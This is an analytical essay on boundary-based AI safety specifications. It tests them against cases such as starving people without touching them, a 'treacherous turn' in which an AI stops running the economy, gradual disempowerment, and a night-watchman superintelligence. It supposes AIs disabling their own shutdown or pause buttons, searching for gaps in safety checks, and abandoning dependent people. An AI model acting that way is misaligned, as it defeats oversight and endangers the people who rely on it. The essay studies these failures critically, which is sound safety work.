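The users whose agents gave up the codebase lost some unfinished work. People who relied on an AI system for food would lose far more if it stopped supplying them, and the system could starve them without touching them or their property. A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked Dalrymple about three cases of grave harm without contact. Dalrymple counted surrounding an occupied house with concrete as a probable boundary piercing, but not destroying someone's food sources or withholding a cure.

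### The house and the food

The first two answers differ because Dalrymple's model of a person includes walking to nearby streets but not getting a meal. One could defend this choice by saying that a person's position is part of the person, while food is part of the surroundings. The model can take the amount of nearby food as an input and correctly predict that someone with none will starve, so destroying the food changes the input without making the model less accurate.

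However, the model could also take nearby walls as an input. It would then correctly predict that someone with concrete on every side stays at home, so the concrete would cause no error. Treating walls and food differently fits how people usually think about imprisonment, but it is an odd distinction for a safety rule to make, since the occupant of the sealed house will also die of hunger or thirst.

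Lakin thought the answer about the concrete depended on how much of the law the membrane includes. The law treats confinement as a wrong in itself, but only if it is complete. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), an English court held that men guarding a closed footway on Hammersmith Bridge had not imprisoned a man by refusing to let him walk on, because he could still turn back. Dalrymple's definition doesn't require confinement to be complete, so closing one road out of four would presumably be a small piercing, and someone would have to decide whether it was too small to count.

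His comparison with what would have happened otherwise causes a separate problem when two systems do the same harm. Suppose two AI systems each pour a complete shell around the same house at the same moment. If either had held back, the other's shell would still have trapped the occupant, so neither system made a difference and, by his comparison, neither pierced the boundary. When two people's fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed, American courts usually avoid this result by holding both people liable.

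### The cure

A commenter asked whether Dalrymple was sure that withholding a cure is no violation even if the disease is about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it. If the rule restricts only what the AI does, withholding the cure is no violation, because the disease crosses the boundary and the AI does not. A night watchman that defended people's boundaries would have to provide the cure, just as it would have to stop a knife attack.

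It can also be hard to say what counts as an omission. In 1915 the House of Lords considered the case of a miner who had gone down a pit, refused to do work he thought was dangerous, and asked to go back up before the end of his shift. The cage was available, but his employer kept him waiting underground for about 20 minutes. The Lords held that this was not false imprisonment, since he had gone down voluntarily and the employer did not yet owe him a ride to the surface. An AI system that ran the lifts in a tower could trap everyone on the top floors in the same way, by not sending the lifts up.

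### An economy that stops

A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The commenter pointed out that the AI would have respected everyone's boundaries while carrying out "an evil treacherous turn".

More careful accounts of doing and omitting don't clearly change this result. The philosopher Jeff McMahan compared two cases in 1993. In one, a boy who has been holding back a flood with his finger in a dyke pulls his finger out, and the town drowns. In the other, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then returns a year later and removes the seal. McMahan thought the boy lets people die, because his help still depended on his continuing effort, whereas the worker kills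 people, because the seal was working without him. An AI that has to keep repairing power stations and driving tractors is more like the boy.

Lakin tentatively replied to the commenter that breaking a promise could count as theft. If Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him a piece of herself, and he plans his life around it. If she then breaks the promise in a way the agreement didn't allow, she takes that piece away from him. On this view, an AI that promised to support people and then stopped would have violated their boundaries.

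This argument works if the AI made a promise. But suppose it only sold people cheap meals, one at a time, on terms that let it stop whenever it liked. It delivered every meal people paid for. Farmers retired because they couldn't compete, and their children didn't learn to farm. When the AI stops selling, it breaks no agreement and takes back nothing it gave. Lakin could argue that thirty years of reliable service amount to an implied promise, but the AI could have printed a warning on every meal, which would defeat the claim of theft and leave people just as hungry.

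Free meals would give the same result. Dalrymple thinks giving people food is probably not a violation if they have the usual amount of control over whether to accept it. Each person could refuse each meal, at least until the last farm closed.

A rule in American tort law fits the case better. There is no general duty to rescue strangers, but someone who takes charge of a helpless person may not abandon them in a worse position than before. The people in this example were not helpless at the start, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover them. It would also have to decide how the AI could end its duty, perhaps by giving twenty years' notice and teaching people to farm again. Both decisions depend on what people need and what they could do before the AI began selling food, which can't be learned from a boundary.

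### Harming someone who never finds out

In another comment on the membranes post, Bob wants to hurt a man called Steve. Bob already knew Steve well when people built an AI to enforce boundaries, so he can work out from memory what kinds of minds Steve would care about. He creates such minds, makes them suffer and never tells Steve. Nothing inside Steve changes, and Bob has taken no information from him.

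Philosophers disagree about whether this harms Steve. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that it is a misfortune for a man if his friends betray and ridicule him behind his back, even if he never learns of it. Others think that something can harm people only if it affects their experience, and on their view the boundary test is right about Steve. The test is right about coercion in either case, because Bob isn't trying to make Steve do anything.

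The test works less well for minds that Bob creates. If they have boundaries, it rules out torturing them once they exist. But Bob could design a mind to suffer from its first moment, and then nothing would need to cross its boundary. Comparing the mind with its past wouldn't reveal the harm either, because it would never have been better off.

The commenter concluded instead that a clever AI that already wants to hurt Steve will find gaps no human has thought of, so patching the known ones won't protect him. The commenter would rather give each person real influence over which preferences an AI adopts about them.

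Another participant in the discussion mentioned isolation as a way to hurt people without piercing their membranes. An AI could isolate a man by being better company for his friends than he is, so that they all leave him willingly.

### Counting options instead of crossings

The sealed house, the missing food and the idle economy all leave people with fewer options. Several researchers have tried to measure lost options directly, without having to locate a boundary.

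Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, in which an AI incurs a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue a list of other goals. Their simulated agents avoided side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would stay stuck, even when the list was just five random goals. But the penalty depends on what the AI can still achieve, so an AI that walls a man into his house would incur little penalty if it could still do nearly everything it could do before.

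Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's options instead. With the setting they prefer, a person's power in a situation *s* is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals *g* the person might have, and V(s, g) is the probability that they would reach the goal if they tried. The estimate allows for what they know, how well they choose and what others will do. Someone who could reach any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

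Suppose a goal means being in a particular place this evening, and the occupant of the house could reach any of 1,024 places, which gives them 10 bits of power. After the concrete, they can reach only four rooms, so their power falls to 2 bits. A second layer of concrete changes nothing, which agrees with Dalrymple. Destroying the food wouldn't change the occupant's power this evening either. But if a goal means being alive in a particular place next year, both acts leave death as the only possible outcome, so the occupant's power is 0 bits. The measure therefore gives the same result for enclosing the house and destroying the food if the time horizon is long enough.

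Heitzig and Potham tested the reverse of the concrete case in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a person from reaching most of the cells. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way.

The results depend on how one counts goals. Suppose the AI walls the occupant in but supplies 1,024 books that they could not have got otherwise. They can now be in any of four rooms with any of 1,024 books, which makes 4,096 goals, or 12 bits. According to the formula, they have more power than they did when they could leave the house.

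In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that later work could give more weight to the goals people are likely to have. But this requires knowing a lot about what people want, and it can miss losses of freedom. Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to talk to, and is glad to stay. If the weights reflect only what he wants, locking the door does not count as a loss.

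Adding up different people's power requires weights too. Under the 2025 version, the AI won't trade away a person's last choice between two options for any gain to one other person, but it can for gains to two. If three people have two options each, the AI can improve its total by leaving one of them with a single option so that the others have eight each. A result in the 2026 paper implies that protecting the last choice against gains to eight billion people would require raising the inequality setting from 1 to about 33.

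### What to compare the options with

An AI that tries to increase people's power would hand over the cure, because its goal doesn't distinguish between acting and failing to act. Using the measure to limit what the AI may do requires a baseline. Turner and colleagues compare three baselines. The table applies them to people's options instead of the AI's and shows whether the AI's conduct counts as a loss for the person affected.

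| What the AI does | Compared with the start | Compared with the AI never having acted | Compared with the AI doing nothing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pours concrete around a house | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Destroys someone's food sources | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Withholds a cure from someone who has since fallen ill | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Cures a fatal disease, then kills the patient | Loss | No loss | Loss |
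| Runs the economy until people can't, then stops | Loss | Loss | No loss |

The first baseline holds the AI responsible for every illness that occurs while it is operating, and the second lets it kill anyone it has saved. Turner and colleagues noticed a harmless version of the second problem, in which a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back so that things turn out as if the robot had never acted. They chose the third baseline partly to prevent this, and partly because it guarantees that an AI that does nothing receives no penalty. In the economy case, that guarantee lets the AI avoid any penalty by doing nothing.

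If "doing nothing" means carrying on as usual, then stopping counts as an act, and an AI that gave someone one meal a day would need a justification for ever stopping. Alternatively, the third baseline could flag the AI's conduct earlier, since each week of cheap food leaves people slightly less able to farm. But each week's effect is tiny, and any threshold that permitted ordinary trade would probably permit it too.

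Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a different comparison. Their simulated assistant moves boxes around a grid to help one user, and the boxes can block a bystander. They compare how much the bystander's actions influence what happens next with how much they would under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the environments. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and the assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same.

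These results show how easily helping one person can shut in another without anyone intending it. But if the assistant were compared with one that cleared everyone's path, serving only one user would count as disempowering the bystander. Yang and colleagues' measure also depends on what the bystander actually does, so, read literally, it would show no loss if the assistant blocked a door the bystander never tried.

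### Depending on someone's goodwill

Heitzig and Potham's measure also creates a problem when people rely on the AI. In their analysis, the AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it estimates that its help is very valuable, it may disable a pause button as well. They suggest making the AI plan as though there were a small chance that it will start acting at random or trying to minimise people's power. An AI that planned this way would have a reason to keep some farms running, in case people could no longer rely on it for food.

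Republican political philosophers would object to the dependence even if that chance were zero. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave isn't free, even though nobody interferes with him, because he can do as he likes only with his master's permission.

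Non-domination captures much of what is wrong in the economy case. People lose their freedom once they can no longer manage without the AI, which may be decades before it stops supplying them, and they lose it even if the AI never stops. The other approaches mostly condemn the AI when it is too late to do anything. Non-domination also shows why a promise alone doesn't solve the problem, since a promise protects people only if somebody could make the AI keep it. Pettit's idea of interference also covers some omissions. He thought that a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine is almost certainly interfering with the customer.

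Some critics reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Matthew Kramer imagined a giant, far stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community, who could rule it but hates the idea and lives quietly in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's neighbours are as free as they were before if there is practically no chance that he will take over. Kramer and Ian Carter add that ordinary ideas of freedom can explain much of what is bad about having a master. For example, a slave who must flatter his master to get a day off is not free to take the day off without flattering him.

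Pettit answers that people can't make themselves free by pleasing whoever has power over them. Kramer's view seems reasonable for a giant whose neighbours have known him all his life, but it is harder to apply to an AI system, because nobody can yet show that the chance of its turning on people is practically zero. Until somebody can, limiting its power is safer than relying on an estimate of its goodwill.

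Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you by acting together, and a government strong enough to stop them could overpower you itself. The same objection would apply to splitting the economy among a thousand AI systems, since all of them could stop working at the same time. If they were copies of one model, they might do so without arranging it. Republican theorists could answer that a coalition that doesn't exist has no will and so can't dominate anyone, but this answer doesn't cover groups that would form very quickly.

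Non-domination also doesn't cover accidents. If a solar storm shut down the automated economy, people would still starve, even though nobody had power over them.

### When no single act is to blame

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also become powerless even if AI improves step by step and no system plans this or ever seeks power. Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, is a co-author.

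The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also need human work. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Even brutal governments have needed people to farm, fight and pay taxes, which has limited how badly they could treat them. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose out to those that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can also use their money to influence the laws that might have stopped them.

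A boundary test assigns zero when a company lawfully ends a contract, a customer picks the cheaper product, or a voter believes a persuasive article, and any number of these acts together still scores zero. A limit on the total therefore can't catch them, as it could the million copies that released a chemical into the valley, each of which crossed people's boundaries slightly. Non-domination is also hard to apply, because a market has no will for people to depend on.

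Measures of power could detect the change, but different measures can record the same change as a gain or a loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while most of the economy comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. Heitzig and Potham's formula might record a gain here, since people could reach more goals than before, but a measure of people's share of all power would record a large loss. Both measures would record a loss in absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

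Critics doubt several steps of the argument. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but finds the economic part "unconvincing as stated". People could, for example, live on shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues say the same of the milder outcome, but they would answer that payments last only as long as the recipients have some influence over whoever pays. Another essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that the argument depends on an estimate of how well institutions serve people now. If that estimate is wrong, everything built on it needs to be re-examined, including the proposed remedies.

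Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that in scenarios like this one, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, so the path could branch or reverse.

He is probably right that people won't simply watch, but they would have to resist while employers and governments still needed them. Protesters who blocked the gates of a data centre to save their jobs would be the first people in this scenario to violate a boundary.

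## The general objection and the proposed repairs

Under a boundary-based test, the protesters would cross a boundary by blocking a gate, but the companies that replaced them with AI crossed none. In a 2024 comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a reader argued that such results are unavoidable because any definition of a boundary will be either too narrow to keep people safe or too wide to be useful.

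### Too narrow or too wide

A narrow boundary, such as the skin, leaves out most of what people need to stay alive. The commenter thought it would be easy, for any such boundary, to list "ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing the membrane". For example, destroying someone's food sources would not pierce the membrane under Dalrymple's definition.

A boundary wide enough to enclose what a person needs also encloses things that other people need. The commenter imagined someone claiming their whole US state as their membrane. If everyone in Ohio did this, no one there could mow a lawn without crossing the boundaries of nearly 12 million others. To let ordinary life continue, the rule would have to assume that everyone had consented to the mowing. The membrane then "isn't doing any work", in the commenter's words, because consent would decide every case.

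The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every reasonably precise definition of a boundary is either narrow, so that someone could torture or destroy the agent without crossing it, or wide, so that ordinary life crosses it all the time.
2. A narrow boundary doesn't come close to guaranteeing safety.
3. A wide boundary has to let most crossings through as implied consent, so consent does the work and the boundary does none.
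4. Therefore, no reasonably precise definition both does useful work and comes close to guaranteeing safety.

The second premise follows from what "narrow" means, and the commenter gives a short argument for the third. The first premise is a conjecture. Another participant objected that the commenter had not shown that it holds for every possible boundary, and asked how anyone could rule out a boundary that stops all harmful information and lets the rest through.

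A later commenter conjectured that someone will prove something similar. The conjecture is that a rule picked at random from those that mention only the state of the boundary will very probably either let an adversary push the agent into states it doesn't want, or be so strict that the rule itself forces the agent into such states. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish the first premise, because designers don't pick rules at random. Almost no random string of characters is a working computer program, but programmers write working programs every day. The conjecture does suggest that to find a good rule, designers would need to know something about what the agent wants.

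The third premise is too strong for boundaries as narrow as the skin. Under English law, touching people without permission can be battery, yet people in a crowd touch each other constantly. Judges used to explain why this isn't battery by saying that people who go out in public implicitly consent to some jostling. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), Robert Goff preferred to recognise a general exception for contact that is acceptable in everyday life. A policewoman had taken hold of a woman's arm to stop her walking away, without arresting her, and the court held that this went beyond the exception. The boundary still mattered, because crossing it was the reason the policewoman needed an excuse. It also determines whose consent is needed, so a surgeon has to ask the patient rather than the patient's brother.

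This defence gets weaker as the boundary widens. If everyone's boundary enclosed everything they cared about, a farmer who wanted to cut down an old oak might need permission from all 500 people in the village. Someone would have to decide whose permission counted, using some criterion other than the boundaries.

Dalrymple and Lakin can accept the conclusion, but anyone who wants one definition to do the whole job cannot.

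### An opponent that looks for gaps

Gaps in a definition matter more if a capable AI is looking for them. The commenter who described Bob's secret harm to Steve compared relying on a membrane to keeping an AI in a box by patching every hole people can find.

How well patching works depends on how many plans the AI searches. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million exploits a gap. An AI that picks one plan at random will almost never exploit a gap, but one that examines ten million plans and prefers those that do will find about ten. Patching half the gaps leaves it with about five, and a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. Patching 99% of them cuts that chance to about 10%, but an AI that examines a hundred times as many plans will again find about ten. Patching can therefore be effective against a search of a fixed size, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, which makes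 larger searches possible.

The commenter was worried about an AI successfully implementing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Some people sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and the commenter argued that a small group of them could dominate the result. If Steve is a heretic, the AI will respect his membrane and look for ways around it.

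The commenter's alternative gives people influence over an AI's preferences about them. This avoids the problem with the oak, because my influence over preferences about me doesn't have to conflict with your influence over preferences about you. However, it protects people mainly against malice. The AI system that bought the dry region's water could have done so without having any preferences about the inhabitants. A system whose only goal was to maximise profits would choose plans that exploit gaps whenever doing so was profitable.

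One reply is that this argument counts against every specification. A hostile superintelligence would also look for gaps in a list of human rights or a tax code. It would look for gaps in the commenter's alternative too, since someone has to define which preferences are "about" Steve. This is correct, but some specifications are still worse than others. The boundary test's gaps are unusually easy to find, since an ordinary person could think of buying the only well.

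Another reply is that Dalrymple never meant the boundary rule to restrain a hostile AI that was free to act. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes a passage from August 2023 in which he proposed keeping superintelligent capabilities in a box and extracting only plans for limited tasks over a limited time. Each plan would have to pass a check against safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries. Steve's commenter accepted that the objection applies only when a clever AI already has the goal of hurting someone.

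These limits would help a lot. A plan to repair a bridge by June offers few opportunities to starve anyone, and people could read it before approving it. But even without hostility, a system that searches for the best plan that passes the check will tend to find gaps in the check. The time limit can also create a gap. A ten-year plan to supply a country with cheap food might pass even if the country would starve when the supply stopped in the eleventh year.

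One participant in the membranes discussion thought that narrow tasks could replace the boundary rule. On this view, an AI that designs computer chips needn't consider whether the factory leaks chemicals, because governments are responsible for preventing that. We treat most machines roughly this way now, but the proposal assumes that governments can regulate quickly enough. It also assumes that AI systems will have narrow tasks, although many agents already act directly on broad instructions.

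### Adding duties to help

Dalrymple's main repair is to add a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. This would deal with some of the worst cases of under-inclusion. An AI with a duty to make sure people have water could not tell the inhabitants of the dry region to work or go thirsty, and one with a duty to keep people fed could not shut down the automated farms.

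The World Health Organization says a person needs between 50 and 100 litres of water a day to meet basic needs. Supplying everyone on Earth with 50 litres a day would take about 150 cubic kilometres a year, which is less than 4% of the fresh water that people already withdraw. The world as a whole therefore has enough water to fulfil the duty, but in a dry valley the water might have to come from a farmer's well. If the farmer refuses, the AI must either cross the farmer's boundary or leave someone thirsty, so designers would have to decide whether the duty or the prohibition takes priority.

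The repair could also make people dependent on the AI's goodwill, for example if it supplied everyone's water. Republican philosophers object to this kind of dependence. Designers could reduce the problem by giving the AI a duty to preserve people's own means of getting water, so that it would mostly protect rivers and fix pumps.

A list of duties also covers only what its writers thought of. A commenter on Lakin's compilation argued that no finite list could ensure humanity's survival, because it is easy to find cases in which following the list would be wrong. Dalrymple's hypothesis requires only that survival be highly probable. But guaranteed water and food would do nothing about blackmail or an employer's demand for sex. A list with that gap may be acceptable in a plan to prevent extinction, but it does not improve the definition of coercion.

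### Borrowing the law's boundaries

In his comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Miyazono suggested using the boundaries that local law already protects. This would cover more cases if the AI also followed the rest of the law, which forbids many acts that cross no boundary, including blackmail in most places.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader approach in 2025, called law-following AI. They argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if the people they work for order them to. The law would place duties directly on the agents, without necessarily treating them as legal persons. An official who wanted to arrest opponents illegally would then have to find people willing to do it.

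An AI that followed the law would also follow laws as bad as the Fugitive Slave Act, although O'Keefe and colleagues' emphasis on constitutional law helps where the constitution is good. Legislators also wrote most laws for people, relying on human limits. A private detective can usually follow someone down a public street legally, and this does little damage to privacy because few people can afford a detective. A system that followed everyone would do the same lawful thing millions of times.

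Many crimes also depend on what a person intended, and there is no settled way to determine what an AI intends. Where the law is unclear, an AI can try to predict how a court would rule. But if it thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would allow an act, someone still has to decide whether 70% is enough.

People can also change the law. If an AI company used only true statements to persuade legislators to let it pump a region's groundwater, the pumping would then cross no legal boundary. We can't judge whether the new law is good by checking whether the company follows it.

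### Forbidding unclear cases, or asking about them

A designer could also tell the AI to treat every unclear case as forbidden. Dalrymple's suggestion that autonomous superhuman systems should never communicate with humans is a rule of this type, since it would block all useful messages to stop the manipulative ones. A margin of caution works best when the boundary is vague. For example, someone who doesn't know how much ethanol is too much can serve none.

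The margin restricts the AI more where several lines are equally defensible, because the AI would have to stay behind all of them. Perplexity's assistant would have to stop shopping on Amazon for its users, even at their request, because Amazon had refused permission. The margin doesn't help with under-inclusion, because buying a well from a willing seller clearly crosses no boundary. Holding back can also be more dangerous than acting. Doctors often can't ask for permission because the patient is unconscious, and if they followed a rule against unclear crossings, they would let the patient die.

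When the affected person can answer, asking seems better than guessing. Asking is clearly right before an operation, but it is hard to do often. If an AI system takes a million actions a day and 1% are unclear, it has 10,000 questions to ask. At two minutes each, people would spend about 333 hours a day answering them. Asking is also hard when one act affects many people. If the owner of the gas turbines in Southaven needed permission from all 116,100 people in the affected area, a single refusal would be enough to shut the turbines down.

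People may also lie about where their boundaries are. In the membranes discussion, Lakin worried that anyone who let others define these boundaries could get "mugged too easily". A man might say the sight of your car crosses his boundary, and offer to put up with it for $500 a month. Lakin thought people who find someone distracting should usually learn to be less distractible. He made an exception for cases where society agrees that self-defence isn't enough, such as someone blowing an airhorn in your ear.

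Another commenter wanted to use technology to make people's own boundaries stronger. This avoids much of the problem of definition, because a lock keeps burglars out without anyone having to define trespass. An AI assistant that warned its user about misleading claims might protect the user's mind in a similar way, although the user would have to trust the assistant. But this kind of technology can't close off the air over a valley, and it won't feed people who have no farms.

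### Conventions that emerge without a designer

Critch hopes that designers won't have to choose boundaries arbitrarily. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he suggests that living systems of almost any kind tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries when they form colonies. Boundaries would then be a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion. He reasons that anyone can define a boundary using general concepts such as mutual information and causation, whereas most preferences are peculiar to whoever has them.

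Critch had no proof of this in 2022, and in March 2023 he still presented it as a judgement. He wrote that he could not give a complete account of which human values other agents were likely to share, but that respect for boundaries was probably one of them.

A result from biology supports part of the idea. John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker showed in 1976 that animals can settle disputes by a convention that favours whoever got there first. Suppose two animals meet at a burrow worth 40 to each. If they fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury valued at −100, so a fight is worth (40 − 100)/2 = −30 to each on average. If neither fights, they share the burrow and get 20 each. Each animal arrives first in half of its encounters.

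The table shows the average payoff to one animal when all the others respect possession, meaning they fight for a burrow they hold and retreat from one they don't.

| What the animal does | Losing a fight costs 100 | Losing a fight costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Respects possession | 20 | 20 |
| Always fights | 5 | 25 |
| Never fights | 10 | 10 |
| Fights only for burrows it doesn't hold | −5 | 15 |

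When injuries are serious, respecting possession is the best response to others who do the same, so the convention can last without a police force or any agreement. This is close to what Critch wants. But the opposite convention, in which the holder always gives way to the newcomer, is also stable, because the payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. Maynard Smith thought that a Mexican spider might follow this convention. If one spider runs into another's hiding place, the resident leaves and looks for a new one. A theorem showing that respect for boundaries tends to emerge would therefore need to explain why agents settle on one boundary convention and not another.

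The second column shows a problem that matters more for AI. When fights cause little injury, always fighting yields 25 and the convention breaks down. An AI that won every fight without injury would get 40 each time. Such conventions work between agents that can hurt each other, so they protect people least against a system much stronger than them. A defender could reply that other AI systems would punish the aggressor, as Assadi argues they would for theft, but this depends on those systems' goals.

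### A night watchman for the world

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes what an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, might do if it enforced boundaries between countries. Neyman took the idea of the night watchman from political theory and later learned that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had considered a similar idea in 2022.

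The watchman would mainly keep the peace. It would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and block or inspect rival superintelligences. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia invaded anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave ordinary murders to national authorities, so it would rarely have to deal with very small boundary crossings.

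Neyman also gives the watchman duties that a boundary rule wouldn't include, such as stopping countries from claiming large, unowned parts of space too early and preventing extortion. In Neyman's example of extortion, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing the pictures crosses no boundary, so the threat isn't coercive under the boundary test. Neyman avoids this problem by making extortion a separate offence, but somebody still has to define extortion. A commenter replied that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because each side uses whatever leverage it has.

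For cases that people can foresee, Neyman wants the major powers to agree on explicit compromises before they build the watchman. He accepts that this might mean an exception allowing China to invade Taiwan, though he would regret it. For other unclear cases, he suggests a court-like body of people, AI systems, or people assisted by AI. Alternatively, the watchman could predict what a particular panel would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power. The major powers could change the watchman's duties by consensus.

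Giving a panel the authority to decide is more realistic than waiting for a perfect definition, but the answers then depend on who is on the panel. A bargain that gives countries influence in proportion to their power would favour strong countries over the weak ones that most need a night watchman. If changes require consensus, any major power could prevent the others from correcting a mistake.

Another commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This is law enforcement if Taiwan is part of China and an invasion if it isn't, so the watchman can't defend the border without taking a side on where the border is. The commenter raised similar questions about a state that commits genocide against a minority that is trying to secede.

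Another comment addresses Critch's original problem of what each side can fall back on if talks fail. Countries can now go to war as a last resort, which affects every negotiation even if nobody mentions it. If the watchman made war impossible, the fallback on Earth might be to keep existing property rights. The commenter doubted that anything similar would work for unclaimed resources in space.

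### How much vagueness a rule can bear

Neyman's comparison with courts raises the question of how precise a rule needs to be. Legal systems depend heavily on vague words. Since at least the 1850s, English courts have decided negligence cases by asking what a reasonable person would have done, although nobody can define this standard exactly. It works because most conduct is clearly reasonable or clearly not, and a judge or jury can settle the rest after hearing what happened. Their decisions also guide later cases.

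A law can be too vague to be valid. From 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, and drivers only had to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down this rule in the case of Rudy Stanko, who had received a ticket for driving at 85 miles an hour. The court found that the rule didn't give drivers fair warning of which speeds were illegal. Montana then set a limit of 75, which was somewhat arbitrary but which drivers could follow.

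An AI that acts at scale would produce far more unclear cases than a person does. Suppose one action in 10,000 is unclear. Someone who takes 100 significant actions a day would face an unclear case about once every three months, while a system that takes a billion actions a day would face 100,000 daily. The American federal district courts receive roughly 400,000 new cases a year, and the system would produce that many unclear cases in about four days. Courts could review only a tiny sample, and the AI would have to settle the rest itself, before anyone had heard from the people affected.

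A vague standard also has different effects when copies of one model apply it. A thousand drivers will differ about what speed is reasonable, and their mistakes will partly cancel out. If one model drives all thousand cars, its estimate of a reasonable speed will apply to every car. In effect, its developer will have set a speed limit for all of them without a vote or a public hearing. The advantage is that the developer can correct a mistake in every car overnight, whereas changing the habits of a thousand drivers takes years.

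The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write and vague standards take more work to apply, so precise rules make more sense when the same situation comes up often. This favours precise rules for AI, because a good rule can be worth a great deal of work if the AI will use it a billion times. But the danger of adversarial search favours vague standards, because a system that looks for gaps can find them more easily when it knows exactly where the line is.

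Tax law has long faced both problems. It contains thousands of precise rules, and taxpayers pay advisers to find gaps in them. In the 1920s, Evelyn Gregory tried to reduce her tax bill by following every step American law required for a company reorganisation, using a new company that existed for only a few days. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the reorganisation had no business purpose. The judges could do this because they understood her plan and what it was for. A reviewer would need to understand an AI's plan equally well to catch it in the same way, preferably before the AI carried it out.
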